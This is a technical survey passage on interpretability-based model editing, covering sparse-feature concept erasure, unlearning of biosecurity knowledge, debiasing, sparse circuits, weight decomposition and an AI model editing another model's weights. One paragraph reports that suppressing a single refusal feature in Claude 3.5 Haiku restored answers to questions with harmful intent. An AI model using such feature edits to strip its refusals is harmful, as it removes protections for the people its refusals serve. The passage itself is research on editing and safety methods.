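The more informative test used a feature for towers, which responded to both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but barely affected churches, presumably because churches have other recognizable parts, such as steeples and stained glass. Suppressing it also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, which would be hard to predict from the label "tower".

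SALVE also estimates how much a class depends on a feature, by finding the smallest α that reduces the class's score to zero, leaving out its bias. For small edits this is approximately

α_crit ≈ Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ / Σⱼ |cⱼ|wᵢⱼxⱼ

where x is the activation for a given image. A low value means that a mild edit is enough to remove the evidence for the class.

Making a classifier unable to recognize churches is evidence of control, but it isn't a repair. Steering with the same features suppressed the class about as well as SALVE did. ROME, a method originally designed to change single facts in language models with a rank-one weight update, also performed about as well. SALVE's advantage over steering is that its effect remains in the weights.

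### Erasing a concept from MLP weights

Unlike a projection, an edit to an MLP neuron's output vector takes effect only when the neuron is active. The MLP layer's output is a sum Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is its output vector, so changing vᵢ has no effect when aᵢ is zero.

PISCES, the method in Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, edits these vectors to make a model forget a concept such as golf or uranium. It uses an autoencoder trained on the layer's outputs, and applies it directly to the vectors in the weights. The method has four steps:

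1. It multiplies each feature's direction by the model's output matrix to see which words the feature promotes or suppresses. An automatic search proposes features whose words belong to the concept, and a person checks them.
2. It encodes every vᵢ and selects those that activate a chosen feature strongly, compared with the highest activation that any vector gives it.
3. In the selected vectors, it sets the feature to a negative value.
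4. It decodes each edited vector and writes it into the weights in place of the old one.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased 11 concepts from two language models and compared the results with those of RMU, which fine-tunes a model so that its activations on the unwanted topic point in a random direction. The table shows the share of the original score that remained.

| | Erased concept | Similar topics | General knowledge |
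|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 97.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 99.3% |

The advantage is clear on Gemma and within the margin of error on Llama. PISCES held up better when the researchers fine-tuned the models on related text, though much of the erased knowledge still returned.

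The fourth step is full replacement on a small scale, since each new vector contains only what the autoencoder could reconstruct. Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoid editing all the vectors because the reconstruction errors add up, and editing concepts that required many features tended to do more damage to the model's general knowledge. Adding only the decoded difference to each old vector, as Jin and colleagues do with activations, should avoid the reconstruction errors.

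Success also depended on whether the concept had clear features of its own in the dictionary. Golf and baseball did and were easy to erase, but uranium did not, and the results were worse. Parameter decomposition methods try to avoid relying on a dictionary learned from activations by decomposing the weights themselves.

### Training a model to stop using features

CRISP, the method of Ashuach and colleagues, gets the condition by training. It first selects features that fire more often and more strongly on a set of unwanted texts than on a set of harmless texts about related subjects. It then trains a LoRA adapter to reduce the selected features' activations on the unwanted texts, keep activations on the harmless texts close to their original values, and preserve fluent writing about the general subject.

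Ashuach and colleagues tested CRISP on WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP reduced accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 68.3% to 30.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on ordinary biology fell from 76.8% to 74.1%. RMU reduced accuracy to 34.5% on the biosecurity questions and 67.8% on ordinary biology. Both methods also made the model's writing on biological topics less fluent. On a scale from 0 to 2, its fluency score fell from 1.24 to 0.77 with CRISP and to 0.56 with RMU.

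The results for cybersecurity were weaker. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy on the dangerous questions fell only from 33.9% to 27.3%. The edited model did worse than the unedited one on the researchers' overall score, which combines forgetting, retained knowledge and writing quality.

Two of the features selected in Gemma had labels that seemed unrelated to biosecurity, one about flowers and the other about financial crises. Ashuach and colleagues found that the "flower" feature also fired on texts about viral replication, and the "financial crisis" feature on texts about poisoning and terrorism. A person choosing features by label would have missed both. Suppressing them could also affect texts about flowers or banks, since the training objective protects only the kinds of harmless text it includes.

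*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) later compared all three methods on eight concepts, using open-ended questions, and found no consistent winner. On Gemma, accuracy on the erased concept was 2.5% after CRISP, 6.5% after PISCES and 8.2% after RMU. On Llama the order reversed, with 4.8% for RMU, 5.3% for PISCES and 5.5% for CRISP.

### Putting a transcoder in the model and editing it

Xue and colleagues supply the missing condition by making the features part of the model. They replace one MLP layer of CodeLlama-7b-Instruct with a transcoder and edit the transcoder's decoder. Each column of the decoder belongs to one feature and has no effect when that feature is inactive.

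Their task was translating 600 functions from Java into D, a less common programming language. CodeLlama often made the same kinds of mistake, such as storing a text's length in the wrong type of number. For each error type, they wrote a correct translation and computed two vectors from it. The key k is the average pattern of transcoder features at the last token of the Java code. The value v is the transcoder output that makes the model produce the correct code, which they found by optimization. The update is

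ΔW = (v − W_dec k)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C records which features tend to be active together in ordinary code. Multiplying ΔW by k gives v − W_dec k, so the edited decoder sends k exactly to v.

This is the ROME formula. Xue and colleagues then apply it only to the columns of features whose activation in k exceeds a threshold. Leaving out features that are zero in k doesn't affect the result for k, because k multiplies those columns by zero, and it protects other inputs that use those features. With their threshold, correcting four common error types changed 69 of 16,384 columns.

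| | Targeted errors corrected | Correct translations broken | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | | 57.5% |
| ROME on the original layer | 29.8% | 16.2% | 57.3% |
| LoRA | 29.1% | 10.4% | 60.3% |
| Examples in the prompt | 12.1% | 2.6% | 61.3% |
| Transcoder edit | 32.9% | 6.9% | 64.0% |

Inserting the transcoder raised accuracy slightly, to 58.3%, before any edit. The edit then fixed about as many errors as ROME but broke fewer than half as many correct translations, which supports the idea that sparse features reduce interference. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt achieved more than half of the total gain without changing the model.

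The features play a smaller role in designing this repair than its name suggests. A person writes the corrected code, and an algorithm selects the features by their activation and calculates the change, so nobody has to read the features. They help afterwards, in checking what the edit changed. For the error with text lengths, the most active features responded to tokens such as "str" and "string". The edited model keeps the transcoder permanently, so whatever the transcoder failed to learn from the old layer is lost. Accuracy on one translation task was unchanged, but this is limited evidence that nothing else was lost.

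### SHIFT: deleting what a person judges irrelevant

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method in which a person's interpretation of the features determines the repair. Marks and colleagues tested it on a classifier that decides from a short biography whether the person is a professor or a nurse. They trained the classifier on data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. The classifier was a single linear layer on top of a language model's activations, averaged over the text.

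The method traces which sparse features influence the classifier's output. It found 67 in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma-2-2B. A person then looked at each feature, judged 55 and 43 of them irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the accuracy for whichever combination of gender and profession came out worst:

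| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Same number of random features removed | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| Features judged irrelevant removed | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| The same, then classifier retrained | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 91.9% | 93.1% |

The random control shows that the improvement depended on which features were deleted. Retraining on the same biased data came close to what balanced data would have achieved. This is impressive because the person never needed an example of a male nurse or a female professor. However, the deletion was an activation edit. The retrained layer has new weights, but the features must still be set to zero whenever the model runs.

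Other comparisons make the result look less impressive. A classifier built from 20 hand-picked keywords reached 67.7% on Pythia and 86.7% on Gemma, where it did much better than deleting features without retraining. According to the survey, nobody compared SHIFT with removing a single direction fitted to gender.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes the most damaging control, a classifier trained on the biased biographies after gender-related tokens were deleted. The classifier worked directly on token embeddings, before the language model had processed the text. It reached 92.7% on balanced data, compared with 89% for a classifier trained on the original balanced data. The post argues that the task is too simple to validate SHIFT, since features that only detect particular words would be enough to pass it.

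Deleting words requires knowing that gender is the problem. A list of features could expose a shortcut that nobody suspected, which would be an advantage over word lists. The biography experiment can't establish that advantage, because the person reading the features knew the task and could easily recognize gender as irrelevant.

### Side effects of changing a feature

Changing a feature often affects more than the concept its label describes. Anthropic's 2024 study of feature steering and social bias found that moderate steering could shift a model's bias scores without much harm to its general abilities, while stronger steering damaged them. Steering a feature related to gender bias also affected age bias. In later comparisons such as AxBench, feature steering performed much worse than prompting.

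Refusal is a more successful example, although a narrow one. According to the survey by Shi and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When researchers added a harmful intention to the questions, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Suppressing one refusal feature raised it to 93%. The preliminary report on this experiment, from November 2025, included no broad test of side effects, so the result doesn't show what else the feature controlled.

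Strong negative values are risky in image generators too. The survey describes a 2026 study by Cassano and colleagues of published methods for erasing concepts with sparse autoencoders. Between 43% and 61% of the edited images had visible defects, compared with 1–2% of images from the original generators. The edits had pushed many activations outside their normal range, but weaker edits left some of the concepts in place. When the researchers used the features only to detect the concept and replaced the affected image patches by another method, the defect rate for one of the erasure methods fell from 57% to 16.3%. The features were active in the right places, and most of the damage came from multiplying them by large negative numbers.

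A feature can also miss part of the concept it appears to represent. In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature for words beginning with S that did not activate on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" carried the information about its first letter instead. This is called absorption. Training can encourage it because the objective penalizes two active features more than one. Deleting the S feature would leave "short" untouched, and the examples that activate the feature most strongly would not reveal this gap.

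### Important features that another training run doesn't find

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) casts doubt on a common way of choosing which features to edit, which is to rank them by how much worse the language model becomes when each one is deleted. In the five models most affected, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked features, depending on the model, had no close match in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start. For 50 features picked at random, the expected average was 19 to 27.

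The cause is a small number of extremely large activations, which many language models produce in their middle layers. These can place up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, which a TopK autoencoder can reconstruct equally well in many ways. For instance, it can represent 10v using one feature along v with activation 10, or two features along v + u and v − u, each with activation 5, so that the unrelated direction u cancels out. Different training runs learn different combinations.

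Deleting the feature along v + u leaves 5v − 5u, so the edit removes half of v and adds an unwanted amount of u. In four models, Delisle and Tan found that removing only the part of a top feature outside the dominant direction did 88–100% as much damage as deleting the whole feature. The feature looks important because deleting it breaks a cancellation, so its apparent importance is weak evidence of what it represents in the model. Preserving ε doesn't help, since h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z) still subtracts 5(v + u).

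The large activations also inflate the usual measure of fidelity. If w₁ is the share of variance along the dominant direction, and the autoencoder reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of everything else ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w₁)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, an autoencoder that explained 99.96% of the total variance left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. An edit based on its dictionary would rely on a much poorer description of the network's ordinary content than the 99.96% figure suggests.

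Delisle and Tan mention SHIFT as an application of this kind of ranking, but that doesn't make SHIFT's result an artifact, because the random control and the accuracy on balanced data don't depend on whether the features recur. The problem was also much smaller in the Gemma-2 models, where 87% and 92% of the top 50 features had a match. The share for Llama-3.1-8B, which both PISCES and CRISP edit, was in between at 56%.

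Their correction removes the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Inserting the reconstruction also degraded the language model by up to 44% less. Even after the correction, only 44–68% of features across the whole dictionary had a match. A repair that edits an unmatched feature therefore depends on one that a second training run might not have produced.

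## Sparse circuits and weight components as the thing to edit

If people could read a network's weights directly, turning an edited feature into a weight change would take little or no work. Researchers have tried to make weights readable by training networks with very few connections and by splitting the weights of a trained network into simple parts.

### A transformer with most of its weights at zero

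In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels (single dimensions) of the residual stream, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many channels.

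They then searched for circuits, the smallest parts of a network that can perform a given task. They wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, a pruning algorithm learned which nodes to keep and froze the rest at their average activation. A node is a neuron or a single channel that a layer reads or writes. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary ones, with nearly all weights nonzero) that predicted text equally well.

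One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. The first MLP layer turns the opening quotation mark into two signals. One neuron is positive for either kind of mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the "any mark" signal to find the position of the opening mark, and copies the "which kind" signal from there to the end of the text.
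3. The copied signal raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that this circuit still works when the rest of the model is removed, and that deleting only these few connections makes the model fail at the task.

Editing this circuit would mean changing the model's weights directly. For example, reversing the sign of the weight that carries the "which kind" signal into the attention head should make the model close strings with the wrong quotation mark. The edit could still have side effects, because the circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between its two neurons and two attention channels and the rest of the network, so these parts may also serve other functions.

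A readable circuit can also expose a fault. Another model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checking whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Repairing the fault would probably be harder than finding it, because attention computes averages by design. A model that counts brackets properly would need a different mechanism, and changing one or two weights may not be enough.

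Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

### Bridges to an existing dense model

Most people who need to repair a model already have a dense one, so Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense model. They linked the two residual streams with learned maps called bridges, placed before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that turns dense activations into sparse ones and a decoder that turns them back. Training aims for accurate translation in both directions. It also aims for hybrids, which start in one model and switch to the other at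 a bridge, to make the same predictions as the dense model.

To carry a change across, the researchers picked one channel in a sparse circuit and measured its activation a on the actual text and a′ on a contrasting text. They then changed the dense model's activation by

Δh = α(a′ − a)g

where g is the decoder's direction for that channel, rescaled to suit the dense model, and α is a strength between 0 and 1.

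They report two cases, both with a four-layer dense model. In the first, the text contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark, and they moved the "which kind" channel towards its value for a single mark. The probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the second, the code ended in "return True", which a new line should follow, and they moved a channel towards its value for "while True", which a colon should follow. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

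Both experiments used steering and left the dense model's weights unchanged. The bridges connect only the residual streams and don't match sparse neurons with dense neurons, so they offer no direct way to translate a weight change in the sparse model into one in the dense model.

### Readable circuits that the full model doesn't use

Pruning accepts any small set of nodes that gives the right answers, even if the full network gets those answers in another way. A replication from February 2026 found that pruned circuits can differ from the full network in this way. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) cites the replication as a warning against judging circuits only by size and accuracy.

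The replication used models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. But pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for the sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she".

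Some circuits worked differently from the models they came from. In one full model, an attention head chose the pronoun by attending to the name. After pruning, that head attended equally to every word, and it still worked only because the remaining nodes barely responded to anything except names. In another circuit, a node detected questions after pruning but not before.

The clearest evidence came from sentences with two people, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first. In the sentences used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% on average. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced a circuit that was accurate enough on the original sentences, but many of these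 circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability in the same-gender test. Editing such a circuit would correct a shortcut that the full model doesn't rely on.

This objection concerns the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is useful. The replication also set deleted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Its author concedes that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though these would have about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. Gao and colleagues had already written that their test of faithfulness was imperfect. Their bracket circuit has better support than most because it correctly predicted a failure of the unpruned model.

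A researcher who works on parameter decomposition replied that the same problem appears there, and blamed deleting every unwanted node at once, which lets an algorithm choose deletions whose errors cancel out. The researcher suggested deleting random subsets of the unwanted nodes, or the subsets that do the most damage, so that a circuit can't depend on one particular combination of nodes being absent.

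### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ask whether a short description can predict where in ordinary text a single weight matters. Without any pruning, they set the weight to zero, find the positions where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write up to 100 short Python rules that describe those positions.

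To score a rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. If L₀ is the intact model's prediction loss, L₁ the loss without the weight, and L_rule the loss when the weight works only where the rule applies, then

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

A recovery of 1 means that the rule covers all the places where the weight helps. If the weight instead works only where the rule does not apply, recovery should be near 0. A weight passes if the first recovery is at least 0.75, the second is at most 0.25, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text. The last condition excludes rules that succeed by covering nearly all of the text. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the rule "the token is *import* or *from*" gave recoveries of 1.00 and 0.00.

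The table gives the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed reliably on ten samples of new text.

| Model | Weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the February replication | 9.6% |
| Dense model from the February replication | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and the weights with the largest effects passed more often, at a rate of roughly a quarter. But most of the nonzero weights still lack a description that could be used for repair. The true share of describable weights may be higher, because the rules can refer only to nearby tokens and can't express something like "inside an open string". The rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. A rule describes when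 a weight matters but not what it does, so an editor would know which inputs a change affects but not necessarily how it affects them.

### Splitting finished weights into components

The near-zero results for dense models suggest that single weights are the wrong unit for reading them. Parameter decomposition looks for better units by rewriting each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

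Component c measures how much of the direction v_c its input contains and writes that amount along u_c. Each component is a rank-one matrix, like the edits that project out a feature direction. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can represent overlapping features. Δ is the part of the matrix that the components leave out.

Many sums give the same matrix, so the method needs a reason to prefer one. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for components of which as few as possible matter on any one input. Their method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), trains a second network that gives each component an importance g_c between 0 and 1 at every token. It then runs the model with each component scaled by a factor m_c:

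y = Σ m_c (v_cᵀx) u_c + m_Δ Δx, with g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

A component with importance 1 must keep its full strength, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. VPD searches for the permitted strengths that most damage the model's final predictions, and trains the components and importances until even those strengths do little damage. The reply to the February replication proposed the same remedy for circuits. A separate penalty keeps the importances low.

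Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD split the model's 24 matrices into about 10,000 components, many of which respond to recognizable contexts. The method also works on attention layers, where it finds components that span several heads.

### Surprised faces and broken German

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes a manual edit to this model. One component responds to the eyes of text emoticons such as ";)" and ":(". The researchers replaced what it writes with the direction that makes the model predict the letter "o", so that every emoticon became a surprised face. If u′ is the new output direction, the weight change is

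ΔW = (u′ − u)vᵀ

This is a very simple form of difference write-back, since the other components and Δ stay unchanged. It also needed no training. Goodfire reports that the unintended effects were about as small as those of fine-tuning, but acknowledges that a performance gap remains.

VPD's training doesn't guarantee that an edit like this has small side effects. It checks that weakening an unimportant component is harmless, but the emoticon edit changed what a component writes. If the activations on some unrelated text contain a little of v, the component's old output there may have been too weak to matter, while its new output pushes the model towards "o".

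A later exploratory experiment on the same model tried to destroy its ability to predict German text while preserving its English. It multiplied one existing component by a trained number instead of adding new weights. Training that number on about four German tokens was enough to raise the model's prediction loss on German to the level of random guessing, about 10.8 nats, while adding less than 0.1 nats to its loss on English. LoRA needed 32 tokens. The comparison gives the component edit an advantage, because the decomposition and the component's label had already drawn on a large amount of text, including German.

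The training objective protected only English from side effects. LoRA usually damaged French, Spanish and Italian, as did an earlier version of the component edit, which rescaled 16 components. The experimenter read their labels, noticed that most referred to foreign languages in general, and kept only the one labeled as German. The new edit left French and Spanish almost untouched but still damaged Italian, and a closer look suggested that the component responds to Italian too.

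A LoRA adapter confined to the same matrix still harmed the other languages, so the benefit didn't come merely from editing the right matrix. Reading the labels made the edit more precise, although one label was incomplete. But destroying an ability is easier than correcting one, and rescaling existing components can't add anything the model hasn't already learned.

### Localized edits in larger models

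Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, found that VPD's components were much less useful in larger models. They decomposed one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. To test the components, they gave a language model judge five text samples, four of which activated the same component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On Qwen, the judge was right 22% of the time with VPD's components, compared with 20% for guessing. It was right 57% of the time with components from their own method, ASPD (activation-supported parameter decomposition).

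ASPD learns activation features and weight components together, with one component per feature. Each component is active when its feature is, and about 32 are active at each token. ASPD trains the active components to reproduce the weight matrix's output, whereas VPD trains components using the network's final predictions. This gives ASPD a more direct training signal in a deep model.

To test edits, Cao and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and chose target features from it. They estimated which components affected each target most, and subtracted them from the original matrix:

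W′ = W − Σ u_c v_cᵀ

They then ran the model on a million tokens and computed

localization = change in target features / (change in target features + change in all other features)

Each cell gives the localization score, followed in brackets by its ratio to the score for deleting the same number of random components. A localization score of 1 would mean that only the targets changed. "Transcoder" refers to using a transcoder's rules as weight components.

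| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target, ASPD | 0.040 (3.1) | 0.013 (2.7) | 0.053 (6.7) |
| One target, transcoder | 0.049 (3.0) | 0.012 (4.3) | 0.050 (2.5) |
| One target, VPD | 0.017 (0.9) | 0.004 (0.5) | 0.020 (0.9) |
| 1 to 50 targets, ASPD | 0.022 (2.8) | 0.008 (1.8) | 0.044 (11.1) |
| 1 to 50 targets, transcoder | 0.027 (2.4) | 0.008 (4.0) | 0.039 (2.0) |
| 1 to 50 targets, VPD | 0.015 (0.9) | 0.004 (0.4) | 0.017 (0.8) |

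ASPD's edits target the intended feature much more precisely than random edits do, but even at the best ASPD score, about 95% of the measured change fell on other features. Some of that may be harmless, since there are tens of thousands of other features and a small change in each adds up. The score measures activations at one matrix, not whether the model's answers changed.

The ratios also exaggerate the differences between methods. On Qwen, ASPD and the transcoder have almost the same localization for one target, but their ratios are 6.7 and 2.5. The ratios differ mostly because the random edits were less localized with ASPD's components.

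With several targets, ASPD's localization fell on all three models. Its ratio on Qwen still rose to 11.1, presumably because the random edits deteriorated faster. The multi-target rows average over sets of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 features, so they don't show how quickly precision declines as the number of features grows. They also can't be compared cleanly with the single-target rows, because Cao and colleagues deleted up to 50 components for a feature there, but at most 10 per feature in nearly all the larger sets.

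Some side effects probably arise because ASPD's components are active only at certain tokens, but subtracting u_c v_cᵀ affects every token where the input contains some of v_c. Projecting out a feature direction had the same problem in the golf and tennis example. VPD's training addresses this by requiring the model to work without a component wherever that component is unimportant. Cao and colleagues agree that this should help in the ideal case, but adding a version of the requirement to the transcoder made its edits less localized on GPT-2 small and Qwen, and no more localized on Gemma.

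They also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and tried a more specific edit. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". One attention head helps by attending to the second "John", which leads later heads to avoid that name. Deleting a pair of components that detect a preposition and a repeated name greatly reduced the head's attention to "John". Other components were broader than an editor would want. For example, the researchers found one for "the word after a name" but none for "the word after John".

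### Connections that mislead

The connections between components can be misleading even when the components themselves are perfectly readable. Two parts of a transformer that communicate through the residual stream have no weight directly connecting them. Researchers call the strength of their connection a virtual weight, and it is the dot product of the direction one part writes and the direction the other reads. Because of superposition, many of these directions overlap, which creates unneeded connections. Turner and colleagues define interference weights as the connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior.

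They found that in a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favors "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training data. Other paths through the network outweigh this connection, so its effect on the predictions is about a thousandth of that of the most effective connections from "IN". Someone looking for faults in the weights might well start with this connection, but fixing it would barely change the predictions.

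Turner and colleagues therefore rank connections by their effect on the model's predictions instead of by their size. The network's 2.9 million parameters expand to about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the prediction loss by only 0.01 nats, but about 100 million connections remain, even though the model is very small. In a random sample of all the virtual weights, nearly half helped the model on average.

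They expect similar interference between the components that VPD finds. Cao and colleagues partly guard against it by multiplying the dot product of two components by a measure of how strongly the two are active together. This filters out connections that the model never uses, but it can fail to filter out one like "utions", which the model uses but other contributions outweigh.

Interference weights are also hard to remove. Suppose an input token writes the direction (1, 0), and three possible next tokens, A, B and C, read the directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) respectively. Only the connection to A is useful.

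| Direction the input writes | Connection to A | Connection to B | Connection to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 | −0.75 |

Changing the input's direction to remove the unwanted connection to B creates a new one to C. Only (1, 0) gives 1 for A and 0 for C, so any other direction changes at least one of those connections. Changing the direction that B reads would instead alter B's connections with other inputs. Turner and colleagues point out that deleting a single virtual weight doesn't correspond to any edit of the original parameters, so a person can cross out "utions" in the readable form but can't write that deletion back.

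## Language models that diagnose a fault and edit the weights

In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model examines another network, proposes a diagnosis of the fault, and writes a short program that calculates new weights without gradient descent. When the readable form consists of rules, concepts, features or circuits, a person usually has to find the fault and decide how to change it. Here the diagnosis and the program are the readable form, and they cover only the fault, so nobody has to translate the rest of the network. The method is a kind of difference write-back because the program changes the existing weights instead of replacing them.

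The term comes from *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), a blog post that four researchers at MIT published on November 2. It describes eight experiments with GPT-6 Astra. In one, Astra wrote the Breakout network from scratch, and in two others it repaired a trained network.

### How Astra stopped a model from repeating itself

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It often gets stuck repeating the same few lines. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 93% of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make the model better at mathematics without training it. Astra had a Python session with the weights loaded and could run the model up to 50 times, each on a batch of practice problems or texts of its choice.

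*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes the repair. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a version of it that loops. It ran the model on all eight texts and recorded the residual stream at one layer. It then subtracted the average vector for the productive texts from the average for the looping texts and scaled the difference to length 1. The resulting vector, u, is the direction in which the residual stream moves when the model loops.

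Astra then edited the output matrix W of the MLPs in layers 15 and 19. This matrix turns 3,584 hidden activations h into a vector of 1,024 numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream:

Wh = Σ hⱼwⱼ

Here wⱼ is column j of W, and uᵀwⱼ measures how far that column points along u. The edit is

wⱼ → wⱼ − α(uᵀwⱼ)u

With α = 1, the edit removes the column's component along u. Applied to every column, this is the projection (I − uuᵀ)W from the section on sparse features. A larger α reverses the component. For example, with α = 6, a component of 0.5 becomes 0.5 − 6 × 0.5 = −2.5. When the hidden activation is 2, the column's contribution along u changes from 1 to −5, which pushes the model away from looping. The rest of the column stays the same.

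Every edited column changes by some multiple of the same vector u. Let v be the list of these multiples, so vⱼ = −α(uᵀwⱼ) for an edited column and 0 for any other. The whole change to the matrix is then

ΔW = uvᵀ

The product of a column vector and a row vector has rank one. At each token, the edit adds (v · h)u to the residual stream, so it can move the stream only along u, by an amount that depends on the hidden activations h.

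Astra tried different strengths and sets of columns, testing each on a fresh batch of practice problems:

| Columns edited in each layer | α | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | | about 9% |
| All 3,584 | 1 | 33% |
| All 3,584 | 2 | 43% |
| All 3,584 | 3 | 48% |
| 64 | 6 | 55% |

Accuracy reached only 12.5% with a random direction instead of u, so the gain depends on u. The final edit used α = 6 on the 64 columns in each layer that wrote the most along u in looping text. It changed 131,072 weights (2 × 64 × 1,024), or 0.016% of the model. Astra calculated u directly but chose the columns and α by comparing accuracy scores, which Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani would count as fitting.

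### What the repair achieved, and where it failed

| | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The gain on IFEval is good evidence that the edit made the model more reliable, because Astra designed the edit for mathematics and the model's loops also spoil other kinds of answers. But a third of the MATH-500 answers still hit the limit. If nearly all of those were wrong, the edited model solved about 72% of the problems it finished answering, so the mathematical ability was mostly there already.

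TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, an interactive demonstration, gives some idea of how the edit works during a loop. The edit pushed away from u both inside and outside loops, but the push was about two to four times as strong inside loops as in the rest of the same text. The share of tokens in a loop with a probability below 90% rose from 0.4% in the original model to 15.9% with the edited weights, so the model had more chances to leave the loop. These measurements cover only four loops and one control.

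The same approach failed on Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model that rarely loops. Its mathematics score started at 6.8% and never exceeded 7.7%. Takehi and colleagues conclude that Astra could remove an obstacle to an ability the model already had but couldn't add one it lacked.

It's also unclear how often Astra would find such a good edit. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that Astra made only one attempt at each budget of forward runs. With 25 runs instead of 50, it scored just 14.1% on MATH-500 and 39.9% on IFEval, below the 49.0% it had reached on IFEval with ten runs. Since a larger budget gave a worse IFEval score in that case, the success with 50 runs may be partly luck.

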